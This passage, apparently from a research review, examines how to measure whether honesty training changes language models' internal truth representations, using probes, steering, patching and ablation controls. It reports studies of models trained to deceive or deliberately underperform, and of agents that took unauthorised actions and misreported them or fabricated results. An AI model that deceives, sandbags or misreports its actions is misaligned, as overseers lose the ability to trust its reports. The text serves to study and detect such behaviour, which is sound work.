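Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. Honesty training can plausibly change both how strictly a model follows instructions and the probability it assigns to a truthful answer, so the reading of a probe that partly measures either could change for that reason alone.

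### Refitting when nothing has changed

When a frozen probe works but a refit probe fails, that suggests a problem with the fitting. Jayabahu found a clear example by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording, applied it unchanged to the other 14 wordings, and compared it with probes refitted on the ally trials of each wording.

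A refit probe can score poorly on rival trials even when the truth is still readable, because the ally trials used to fit it allow more than one direction. Across wordings, truth AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 with the refit probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 with the frozen probe. Under one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Refitting had picked a different direction, so the low score doesn't show that the wording reversed the model's representation of truth.

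The refit scores varied with the wording even when the model's behaviour was similar. Under two of the wordings, the model deceived rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), yet the refit AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.080. Across the 12 pairs of wordings with similar deception rates, the refit scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen scores differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs that had them.

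Refitting a probe is sometimes better than freezing it. When Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted direction from the game with a stated bit to the version where the model has to infer the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although refit probes reached 1.000. A study of honesty training should report both the frozen and refit readings. If they disagree, researchers should get better data for fitting the probe before attributing the disagreement to the training.

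### The trace that fine-tuning leaves

Comparing two fine-tuned models adds another problem, because a probe may detect which model produced the activations. The clearest example is *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, by Vahideh Zolfaghari. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari trained two LoRA adapters with the same settings, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then tested whether a probe could tell the two versions' activations apart.

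The probes separated the two classes perfectly within the first three layers in four of the models, and reached an AUROC of 0.9997 in the smallest, Pythia-1.4B. They also worked on exam questions from another dataset, with AUROCs above 0.99 in the same four models and 0.91 in Pythia. These results could easily be read as evidence of a general representation of dishonesty, and several standard checks seemed to support that reading. With shuffled labels the AUROC was about 0.5, and answer length predicted almost nothing.

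Zolfaghari then trained two control models on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe could also tell these models apart, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward in all five architectures.

This happens because an adapter changes what a layer computes for every input, so it tends to shift all the activations in a similar way. If the shift is 0.5 along a direction in which activations normally have a standard deviation of 0.1, the two models' activations are on average five standard deviations apart in that direction. A probe can use any of thousands of dimensions, and one such direction is enough to tell the two models apart.

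The honesty direction and the trace of fine-tuning weren't the same direction. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.05 in every model, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because plain cosines are a poor guide to whether probes agree. Removing the trace also increased the honesty probe's log loss by 4% to 23%. Log loss measures error, taking the probe's confidence into account. AUROC couldn't show this increase in error in most of the models because it was already at its maximum.

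A further test reworded 106 questions in three ways: replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, and translating the questions into another language and back. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and version. A direction that represented dishonesty should still have worked when words were replaced with synonyms. But these adapters may have had different settings from the main ones, because Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment.

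Adding the direction to the honest models' activations gave inconclusive results. The rate of incorrect answers didn't rise steadily with steering strength, and at the strengths tested the models often repeated the same words over and over.

This confound is most serious when the probe's labels correspond to different models, as they did here. Studies of honesty training can largely avoid it by using the probe to separate true from false statements within a single model. Both kinds of statement then pass through the same adapter, so a uniform shift cancels out. The shift can still push scores across a frozen probe's threshold, and it will show up in any direct comparison of activations before and after training.

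A frozen probe's readings also drift during unrelated training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a control that helps to separate this drift from a real loss. The paper examines how fine-tuning on harmless data affects a model's representation of harmful requests. It measures retention in 138 fine-tuned models, where retention is the separation between harmful and harmless requests after fine-tuning divided by the separation before.

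| Probe | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | End of template, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, refit | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Request length, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the frozen harmfulness probe lost none of its separation. At the end of the template, just before the reply, it kept only 38% in the models whose refusals had weakened. A probe for the length of the request, which has nothing to do with harm, kept only 58% at the same token, so much of the drop is general drift rather than the loss of a representation of harm.

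Some of the change seems specific to harm. In the models that still refused, the harmfulness probe held up better than the length probe (0.87 against 0.72), but in the models whose refusals had weakened, it held up worse. An honesty study could use the same design by adding a frozen probe for an irrelevant property, such as statement length, and reading both probes at more than one token.

### Beliefs that nobody checked

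A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or it might have learned the reply as a reflex. If honesty training then changes both the model's answer and a probe reading, it may have corrected a false belief or removed a reflex rather than stopped the model from lying.

In the June 2026 study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney surveyed seven families of open-weight models that researchers had trained to deceive. None came with enough evidence of a hidden belief to support confident claims about lie detection. Many of these models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is prone to false confessions. When asked about four hidden behaviours it doesn't have, it admitted to them on 17.5% to 20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If honesty training makes a model like this confess more often, some of the apparent gain in honesty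 may come from false confessions.

The 13 models in Cooney's own experiments come from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some, for example, assume the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender, while others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. To make each model, Cooney wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the original model's replies under it, including the written reasoning. Another model lightly edited these replies, and Cooney used them as training data without the system prompt. The evaluation included only replies whose reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief.

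Because training had also shaped the reasoning, Cooney looked for the beliefs on unfamiliar tasks that included no questions about them. One task was to translate a first-person sentence into French, where the grammar reveals the speaker's gender. On tasks like this, the models assumed the trained gender 60% of the time if they were based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% of the time if they were based on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

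The table shows how much lower the detectors scored than they did on models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
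| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the choice of threshold. Cooney set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. At that threshold, the first probe could barely tell lies from honest answers, although it still ranked them better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.75.

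Fine-tuning does not explain the whole drop. When Cooney put the gender behaviour into a system prompt and left the weights alone, the first probe and the output-probability detector were near chance in balanced accuracy. They failed on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. An outdated probe cannot explain the drop, because Cooney refitted all three detectors on each trained model.

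Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better in a similar setting. Their most flexible probe distinguished a false denial of a hidden goal from an identically worded true one with an AUROC of 0.995. The denials came from two differently fine-tuned models, so traces of the fine-tuning might have helped the probe, although its training data came from elsewhere. Either way, a detector's failure on a model trained to lie is poor evidence that the model no longer represents the truth.

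The remedy of checking beliefs first is partly circular, because researchers need some way of detecting a lie to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. They can therefore study only lies that at least one method can detect. In Cooney's study, that method was reading the model's reasoning, which helps explain why a judge that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

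Wrong labels can also hide a good probe. Cooney had a model check the reference answers in the harm-pressure choice data from Liars' Bench. It disputed 34% of those for replies labelled as lies and 13% of those for replies labelled as honest. Suppose, as a worst case, that all the disputed replies had the wrong label. A perfect detector would rank a pair correctly when both labels were right, incorrectly when both were wrong, and correctly half the time otherwise. Its AUROC would be

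0.66 × 0.87 + ½ × (0.66 × 0.13 + 0.34 × 0.87) ≈ 0.77.

Al Zami and colleagues' layer-40 probe scored 0.68 on this dataset, which looks fairly good given that ceiling. Cooney is unsure how much the disputed answers affect results in practice.

### Readings that move with the prompt

Prompts can change internal readings a great deal while the weights stay fixed. Long and colleagues compared truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions using sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation using a few features from a very large set. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truthful and neutral instructions produced similar features, while deceptive instructions produced a sharp shift, mostly around layers 10 to 15. A study that used a deceptive prompt before training and a neutral one afterwards would find this shift even if training had no effect.

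A conversation can have a similar effect without an instruction to lie. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an experiment that replayed pre-written conversations to a model and tracked a direction for factual accuracy. In one conversation, the model plays a role, talks about the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The direction kept working for generic questions, but it reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that factual answers scored as less factual than false ones.

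A probe reading can change because the model is processing different text. Honesty training makes this more of a problem because it changes the model's wording, so the text will differ if each version writes its own replies. Researchers can feed both versions the same text, but at least one of them will then process words it wouldn't have written. It is probably best to test both ways, since a change that appears only on the models' own replies might be a side effect of different wording, which identical text rules out.

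Even small changes in an instruction's wording shift the model's activations, including on trials where its task stays the same. Across the 14 alternative wordings in Jayabahu's experiment, the final-layer activations moved by an average of 24% of their length on ally trials and 36% on rival trials, relative to the same trials under the reference wording. The shifts were almost the same size for both trial types up to layer 12 and diverged from layer 16 onward.

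### Controls for a before-and-after study

The oldest relevant control tests for memorisation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them from the activations or learns the task by itself. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

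A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Ranking probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on the language model's first layer were more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points).

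One control for a truth probe is to train it on arbitrary labels, with every statement about a random half of the dataset's cities labelled "true" and the rest "false". If the probe predicts these labels on new statements about the same cities, it can memorise cities, and some of its accuracy on real truth labels may also come from memorisation. Researchers should run the control on the model both before and after training, since a refit probe might improve only because training made cities easier to tell apart.

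Shuffling the labels completely is a weaker check. Zolfaghari's probes passed it even though fine-tuning had left a trace unrelated to honesty, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the trace. Shuffling is still useful for finding mistakes in the analysis, particularly with many repeats. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles across three model seeds, and on one task the average control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502 while the real probes were almost perfect. Duplicates need a separate check. Zolfaghari found that near-identical activations in both the training and test data had inflated the scores, and fixed this by keeping each group of duplicates in the same split.

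A more targeted control tests for a specific suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so the probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In a study of honesty, the shortcut might be the kind of pressure in the prompt. Shuffling the honest and dishonest labels within each kind would show whether the probe detects more than the kind of pressure.

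Researchers can test whether a direction depends on particular wording by paraphrasing the test statements. Ideally, they would run the same probe on the paraphrases in both the original model and the trained one, because truth probes lose accuracy on unusual wording even without honesty training. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the probes' AUROC falls as rewording makes statements less predictable to the model, and that it falls much more steeply in Llama-3.1-70B than in Gemma-3-12B. A drop on paraphrases therefore counts against honesty training only if it is larger than the drop in the original model.

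If truthful and untruthful replies follow different prompts, a probe can tell them apart by the prompt alone, as Nyoma's probe may have done. Using the same prompts for both prevents this. In the role-play tests of von Klinski and colleagues, the models gave false answers only when prompted to play a character, so the researchers also placed the true answers after that prompt so that only the answers differed. A study of honesty training could likewise place both a truthful and an untruthful reply after each pressure prompt.

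One run is not enough, particularly for readings in the middle of the range. On a simpler version of Jayabahu's game, Qwen2.5-7B had truth AUROCs of 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531 with three seeds. The first would suggest a reversed representation, and the other two would suggest none.

The most informative control is a comparison model trained on data unrelated to honesty. It should match the honesty-trained model in adapter rank, learning rate, number of steps and reply length, and ideally there should be several such models, each trained on different data. Suppose a frozen truth probe has an AUROC of 0.70 under pressure in the original model. It scores 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88 in three honesty-trained models, and 0.75, 0.78 and 0.81 in three models trained on unrelated data. The average gain from honesty training is 0.16, but unrelated training accounts for 0.08 of it. The other 0.08 is reasonably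 credible as an effect of the honesty data because the two sets of scores don't overlap. If the scores in the unrelated models had ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, the same gain of 0.16 would be almost no evidence of an effect specific to honesty.

Comparison models trained on unrelated data, such as recipes or poems, would control for the general effects of fine-tuning, but not for practice at answering factual questions. Another model, trained on correct answers to neutral questions with no pressure to lie, would help distinguish a gain in honesty from a gain in accuracy.

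## Truth and honesty directions compared, transferred and removed

A model's activations can separate true statements from false ones along many directions, so a probe that is accurate after training doesn't show that the original direction is still in place. Researchers can check this by comparing the directions found before and after training. They can also transfer a direction from one version of the model to another, or remove it, and see how the answers change.

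### Truth and refusal after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning and with the Instruct version, and compared the base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B. For each version, they computed a truth direction as the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. They report that the truth directions had high cosine similarity across versions.

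They then tested whether the directions were interchangeable in practice. They fitted probes on five datasets of simple statements and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. They also steered with each direction and measured the change in D = P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"), the model's preference for calling a statement true. For a false statement, the effect is

(D after − D before) / (1 − D before),

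so 1 is the maximum. If D rises from −0.8 to 0.6, the effect is 1.4 / 1.8, or about 0.78.

For comparison, they computed a refusal direction in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two rows are averages over the six datasets.

| Test | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a truth probe | 92.7% | 93.2% |
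| Effect of steering with the truth direction | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

The base model's truth direction works as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own direction. In Mistral, swapping one for the other changed the steering effect by at most 0.02.

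The refusal results show that the method can detect a change. If every direction transferred between versions of a model, the refusal direction would have too. But the contrast is less clear than it looks in the table. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction lowered that only to 17%, so there was little refusal from which to find a direction. Du and colleagues also chose the best token position for the refusal direction separately in each version, which could by itself lower the similarity. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base model's refusal direction cut the chat model's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% left after removing the chat model's own direction. In Gemma-2-9B the gap was much larger (87% against 0%).

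A difference in format could also make an unchanged direction look different, since researchers usually give base models plain text and chat models text inside a chat template. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) checked this by fitting a truth probe on plain statements and applying it to statements inside a template. The template shifted all the scores by a constant but left the direction intact, so the paper reports gaps between groups of statements rather than absolute scores. Studies of honesty training can mostly avoid this problem by using the same template before and after training.

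Du and colleagues tested only factual statements, with no pressure to lie. Their results are compatible with the finding in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that post-training moved the direction for sycophantic lying away from the direction for factual truth, because the first can move while the second stays where it is. A study of honesty training should therefore also compare directions fitted to the kinds of lies the training is meant to prevent.

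### Patching between two versions of a model

Copying a whole activation from one version of a model into another tests more than transferring a single direction does. Du and colleagues first patched activations within one model. They took pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and token at a time. They mapped where the model stores the fact by recording which patches moved its answer toward "TRUE". The maps for the base and Instruct versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, including one built from facts in the fine-tuning data.

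Activations patched from the base model into the post-trained models almost always worked, but those patched in the other direction often failed. So post-training seems to keep the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones that the base model can't use.

The same technique could locate the effect of honesty training. Take a prompt on which the original model lies and the trained model doesn't, and patch in both directions:

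- Copy an activation from the original model into the trained one. If the trained model lies again, its honesty depends on something that training changed at or before that layer. If it stays honest, changes in later layers or at other tokens are enough.
- Copy an activation from the trained model into the original. If the original now answers honestly, the changes up to that layer are enough, and the original's later layers can already make use of them. If it still lies, the result is ambiguous, because the original may be unable to use the new representation.

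In Laubrock's experiments on negated statements, patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model carried over most of the improvement in OLMo 2 but little of it in Apertus. The weak result in Apertus might mean that the improvement came from elsewhere in the network, or only that the base version of Apertus couldn't use the new activations.

Patching also copies everything in an activation, including changes in tone or format that have nothing to do with honesty. This makes it a poor way to find out what a difference made by training represents, although it is a good way to find the layers where that difference occurs.

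### How low a cosine has to be

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a far lower similarity, though for a different concept. Nabi looked for the direction that separates Qwen3-0.6B's activations on 200 reasoning problems from those on 200 factual questions of similar length. Nabi then did the same in a public version of the model that someone else had trained on maths problems with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 when the direction was the difference of means and 0.445 when it was the weights of a fitted probe. Yet the probes separated the two kinds of question perfectly in both models.

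Nabi distinguishes three questions: whether the information can be decoded, whether the same direction carries it, and whether the same computation uses it. The results concern only the first two.

The cosine of 0.45 is hard to interpret. Random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the two directions clearly overlap. But many features separate Nabi's two groups, since a classifier that saw only the words in the questions had an AUROC of 0.991. If the probe switched from one of these features to another, the cosine would fall even if nothing connected with reasoning had changed.

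Sampling noise can also lower the cosine. Suppose the true difference between two groups is a vector of length 5 in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the activations in each group vary around their average with a variance of 1 in every dimension. With n examples per group, the estimated difference contains a random error with an expected squared length of 2 × 1,000 / n. For n = 100 this is 20, nearly as large as the squared length of the true difference, which is 25. Fitting the direction twice, on fresh examples from the same unchanged model, would then give a cosine of about

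25 / (25 + 20) = 0.56,

even though either direction would rank more than 99% of pairs correctly.

Researchers can correct for sampling error if they know the cosine between repeated fits within each model. Suppose that cosine is 0.56, and the cosine between the directions before and after training is 0.45. If all the fits use separate examples, the cosine between the true directions is about 0.45 / 0.56 = 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees instead of 63. The correction would not apply in Nabi's case, because both models saw the same 400 questions and so probably shared much of the sampling error. Sampling error therefore probably explains less of the low cosine there.

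The direction also depends on the fitting method. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, derived an honesty direction by logistic regression and compared it with the difference-of-means direction from the same data. The average cosine was 0.94 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but only 0.80 in Qwen3.6-27B. Two standard methods can therefore give directions about 37 degrees apart in the same model, without any further training.

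A before-and-after cosine therefore needs a baseline from repeated fits in each model, several training runs with different random seeds, and models trained on unrelated data. Suppose repeated fits have a cosine of 0.90 and training on unrelated data lowers it to 0.85. If honesty training lowers it to 0.60 with every seed, the honesty data probably rotated the direction. If unrelated training instead lowers it to 0.62, the comparison shows no clear effect specific to honesty training. Noise in dimensions that hardly vary can also produce a low plain cosine, so the Mahalanobis version should be reported too. Du and colleagues' result depends less on these controls, because noise tends to lower cosines rather than raise them, and their transfer tests agree with the result.

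### Steering toward honesty

Herbster and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that one of these directions can affect honesty, which comparing directions doesn't show. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts that differ only in the closing instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The honesty direction separates the model's average activations under the two prompts.

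The researchers tried three ways of steering. The simplest adds the same amount to every token's activation. The other two change only tokens on the dishonest side of the probe's threshold. One moves them to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other moves them in proportion to their distance from the threshold. With a threshold of zero and a target of 3, a token 0.1 below the threshold would move by 3.1 under the fixed-target method, but by only 0.8 under the proportional method at the strength they used for Llama.

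The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, so a drop in the score suggests that steering damaged the model's general knowledge or its ability to use it.

| Steering | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Same amount for every token | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Move to a fixed target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Move in proportion to distance | 75.5% | 78.9% |

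The direction came from admissions of mistakes, whereas MASK mostly involves other kinds of lies, so a single direction can affect honesty on tasks unlike those used to find it. The proportional method's gain of about 22 points is more convincing than the largest gain because the method lowered MMLU scores much less. Gains on MASK were largest for known facts and facts provided in the prompt, and smaller for tasks such as reporting statistics.

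It is less clear that the direction represents honesty. Another model rated the honesty of replies to Herbster and colleagues' own test questions from 0 to 100. The average was 93 with the honest prompt and 24 with the dishonest one. Steering to a fixed target under the dishonest prompt raised the average to 77 when applied to every token, but only to 42 when applied to the reply alone, so much of the effect depended on changing how the model processed the prompt. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering weakens the dishonest instruction before the model begins its reply. If so, the direction may have more to do with being told to deflect than with honesty in general.

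Herbster and colleagues' other experiments count somewhat against that reading. In a version of the game Among Us, where secret impostors lie to win, they steered only the impostors. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the fixed-target method and to 80% with the proportional one. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because, they say, these methods cause no measurable loss of capability, but the fixed-target method lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points. Some impostors may simply have played worse, so the 80% figure is more reliable.

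They also fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the honesty direction from before the fine-tuning raised the score to 79.4%. They conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but the result shows only that the old and current directions overlap. Steering along a direction 50 degrees away from the current one would still have cos 50°, or about 64%, of the effect along it.

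Steering can also help only on the kind of lie used to find the direction. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes language-model agents that took actions without permission and then sometimes misreported them. A linear probe could partly predict the false reports before the agents wrote them (AUROC 0.745). The researchers built a separate honesty direction from episodes in which one of the agents, Muse, had acted and then asked for permission as if the action were still pending. Steering Muse's reasoning along this direction cut false reports in such episodes from 71% to 44%, while a random direction left the rate at 69%. In other episodes after an unauthorised action, the rate was 60% with steering and 48% without it, and a preregistered test found no improvement. When the researchers rebuilt the direction from these other episodes, it did not work at any strength they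 tried.

The result in *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks more favourable. Agents built on Qwen3-14B ran into obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file, and could either report the problem or fabricate a result. A detector identified deceptive runs before the deception happened, with an AUROC of about 0.9, and steering turned 56.0% of a selected set of these runs honest. But the direction came from the same five types of task on which it was tested, so the results give little evidence of whether it works on other kinds of deception. Some deceptive runs might also turn honest on a second attempt without steering, so the 56.0% should be compared with the rate in unsteered reruns.

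Adding a direction to a model's activations may raise honesty on many tasks even if training raised it through a different mechanism. Steering is therefore better evidence of what a direction can do than of what honesty training changed.

### Removing the truth direction

Removing a direction tests more directly whether a model's answers depend on it. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models labeled as true 41% to 89% of the false claims that were believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. Truth probe readings shifted the same way, so the role seemed to have changed what the models represented as true.

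Removing the truth directions, however, reduced the effect of the role by only 0% to 13%. If a model endorsed 5% of these falsehoods normally and 65% in the role, a 13% reduction in the effect would still leave it endorsing about 57%. The result was similar for a probe at the token where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe's readings can therefore correlate strongly with the answer even when what the probe measures does little to produce it.

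*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares two kinds of statement that are both false today and cover the same topics, but only one of which the historical character should believe. A probe that distinguished the two kinds was almost at right angles to the truth probe. A model could therefore produce its answer from a representation of what the character would accept, which would remain after the truth direction was removed. This is only a possible explanation of Ghosh's results, since the two studies are separate.

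Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Also, a model playing a medieval scholar isn't clearly lying. Even so, the result is a serious warning for studies of honesty training, because a truth probe's readings could improve on every held-out task as a side effect of whatever made the model more honest.

### Removing the change that training made

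The truth direction existed before honesty training, so removing it mainly tests what the original model already had. A sharper test removes only what training added. Run the original and trained models on the same text and average the difference between their activations at one layer:

s = average of (h_trained − h_original).

Any fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representations, so researchers should first subtract the average shift in comparison models trained on unrelated data from the shift in the honesty-trained model. If the honesty-trained model moved by (3, 4) and the comparison models moved by (3, 0) on average, the part specific to honesty training is (0, 4).

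Resetting an activation's component along s to its value in the original model is a better way to remove the shift than ordinary ablation, which sets the component to 0. If the component is 2 in the original model and 5 in the trained one, resetting it to 2 removes only the change from training, while ablation also removes the original 2. Resetting requires running both models on the same text.

The full test would then go as follows.

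1. Compute the shift on the training tasks only, and use those tasks to choose the layer.
2. Run the trained model on several dissimilar held-out tests, resetting the component along the shift at each token.
3. Repeat the runs, but move the activations equally far along random directions.
4. Ask the neutral questions in every condition, to check that the model still has the same beliefs.

Here are invented results for three held-out tests. The figures are gains in honesty over the original model, in percentage points.

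| Held-out test | Gain from training | Gain with the shift removed | Gain with a random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting a user's wrong opinion | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| Admitting an earlier falsehood | 16 | 4 | 15 |
| Not inventing statistics | 14 | 13 | 13 |

On the first test, removing the shift erases 15 of the 20 points gained, and removing a random direction erases 2. So about 13 points, or 65% of the gain, depend specifically on the shift. The result is similar on the second test (11 of 16 points), but the gain on invented statistics hardly depends on the shift. These results would support a mechanism shared by two kinds of honesty, plus a separate learned behavior for the third.

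The test needs enough prompts to distinguish the effect of removing the shift from that of removing a random direction. If the original model is honest on 50% of the prompts in the first test, the trained model is honest on 55% with the shift removed and 68% with a random direction removed. With 500 independent prompts in each condition, the standard error of this 13-point difference is about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. With only 100, the standard error is about 7 points and the result would be inconclusive. Using the same prompts in both conditions should reduce the error.

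A random direction is also a weak control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, it typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any particular direction the model uses, so removing it would rarely do much harm. A stronger control would move the activations equally far along a direction in which they naturally vary a lot, or along the shift caused by unrelated fine-tuning. If that also cut the 20-point gain to 6 or 7 points, the original result would be little evidence about honesty.

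None of the studies in this section ran this test on a model trained for honesty. Du and colleagues compared directions before and after general post-training, Herbster and colleagues added a direction, and Ghosh removed truth directions to study role-play.

### Backup pathways

If a gain in honesty survives the removal of the shift, training may still have changed a mechanism that the shift was part of. Suppose training strengthens two pathways from 0 to 2 each, and the model answers honestly when their sum exceeds the pressure in the prompt. At a pressure of 1.5, the trained model is honest because the sum is 4. It stays honest if researchers remove either pathway alone, because the remaining 2 still exceeds 1.5. It lies again only if they remove both. Researchers who tested each pathway separately would conclude that neither mattered.

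At a pressure of 3, by contrast, the same model needs both pathways to be honest, so removing either one cancels the whole gain, and each appears to account for 100% of it. The share of a gain lost by removing a pathway therefore doesn't measure how much that pathway contributed, and these shares don't have to add up to 100%.

*From Directions to Cones* describes sets of directions, called cones, in which every direction affects whether a model judges a simple statement true. Honesty training could shift activations along several of these directions at once. Researchers can look for this by removing the main shift, computing what remains of the difference between the two models, and removing that as well. If the gain disappears only after several rounds, the mechanism may still be shared, but it isn't a single direction. But removing more directions makes damage to something else more likely.

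Later layers can also restore what researchers remove at one layer, as happened in Fel and colleagues' bird classifier. Resetting the shift at every later layer too would prevent this, but it is a larger intervention. For these reasons, if the gain survives the removal, that is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than its disappearance would be for one, as long as the removal has not harmed the model in other ways.

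### Off-target damage

Removing a direction can make honesty gains vanish by damaging the model. Herbster and colleagues' fixed-target steering, for example, was meant to affect honesty but also lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. If removing the shift lowers accuracy on neutral questions from, say, 90% to 70%, the model has lost or changed some of its beliefs, which may explain the apparent loss of honesty.

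Researchers can limit the comparison to facts on which the model gives the same stable answer with and without the shift. If honesty on those facts still falls from 72% to 58%, the effect on honesty is probably real. If it falls only to 70%, most of the overall drop came from the damage.

Damage from an ablation can also hide a real effect. MASK doesn't count evasive replies as lies, so an ablation could turn most honest answers into evasive ones and leave the score nearly unchanged. Counting honest answers, lies and evasions separately would reveal this.

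The shift may also lie along a direction that honesty already depended on before training, which is another reason to run the ablation on the original model. Suppose ablation lowers the original model's honesty from 50% to 40% and the trained model's from 70% to 55%. The trained model is still 15 points ahead when both are ablated, but only 5 points ahead of the untouched original. Most of the apparent loss of the training gain therefore comes from damage that ablation does to both models. Resetting the component to its original value avoids much of this problem, because it never removes more than training added.

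Even a clean result wouldn't establish what the shift represents. It might make the model's answers depend more closely on its beliefs, make the model play a more candid character, or make it less obedient to instructions to deceive. Obedience is the easiest of these to test. If removing the shift also makes the model follow more of the harmless instructions it had started to ignore, such as a request to answer in French, the training probably changed how the model treats instructions in general.

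## Experiments that train the internal representation directly

Most honesty training grades a model's answers, and researchers examine the internals afterwards. In a few experiments, researchers instead train the weights until the model's activations reach a chosen target, such as the honest side of a probe's threshold, and then test whether its answers have become more honest. If honesty improves on many kinds of task, the internal change can affect all of them, although ordinary honesty training might still work differently.

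In 2023, Zou and colleagues trained low-rank adapters to shift a model's internal representations toward an honesty direction. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, and to avoid leakage from it, they took the prompts for both finding the direction and training the adapters from a general instruction dataset. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose steadily during training, but that test measures correctness rather than honesty, which more recent experiments test more directly.

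### Training against dishonesty probes

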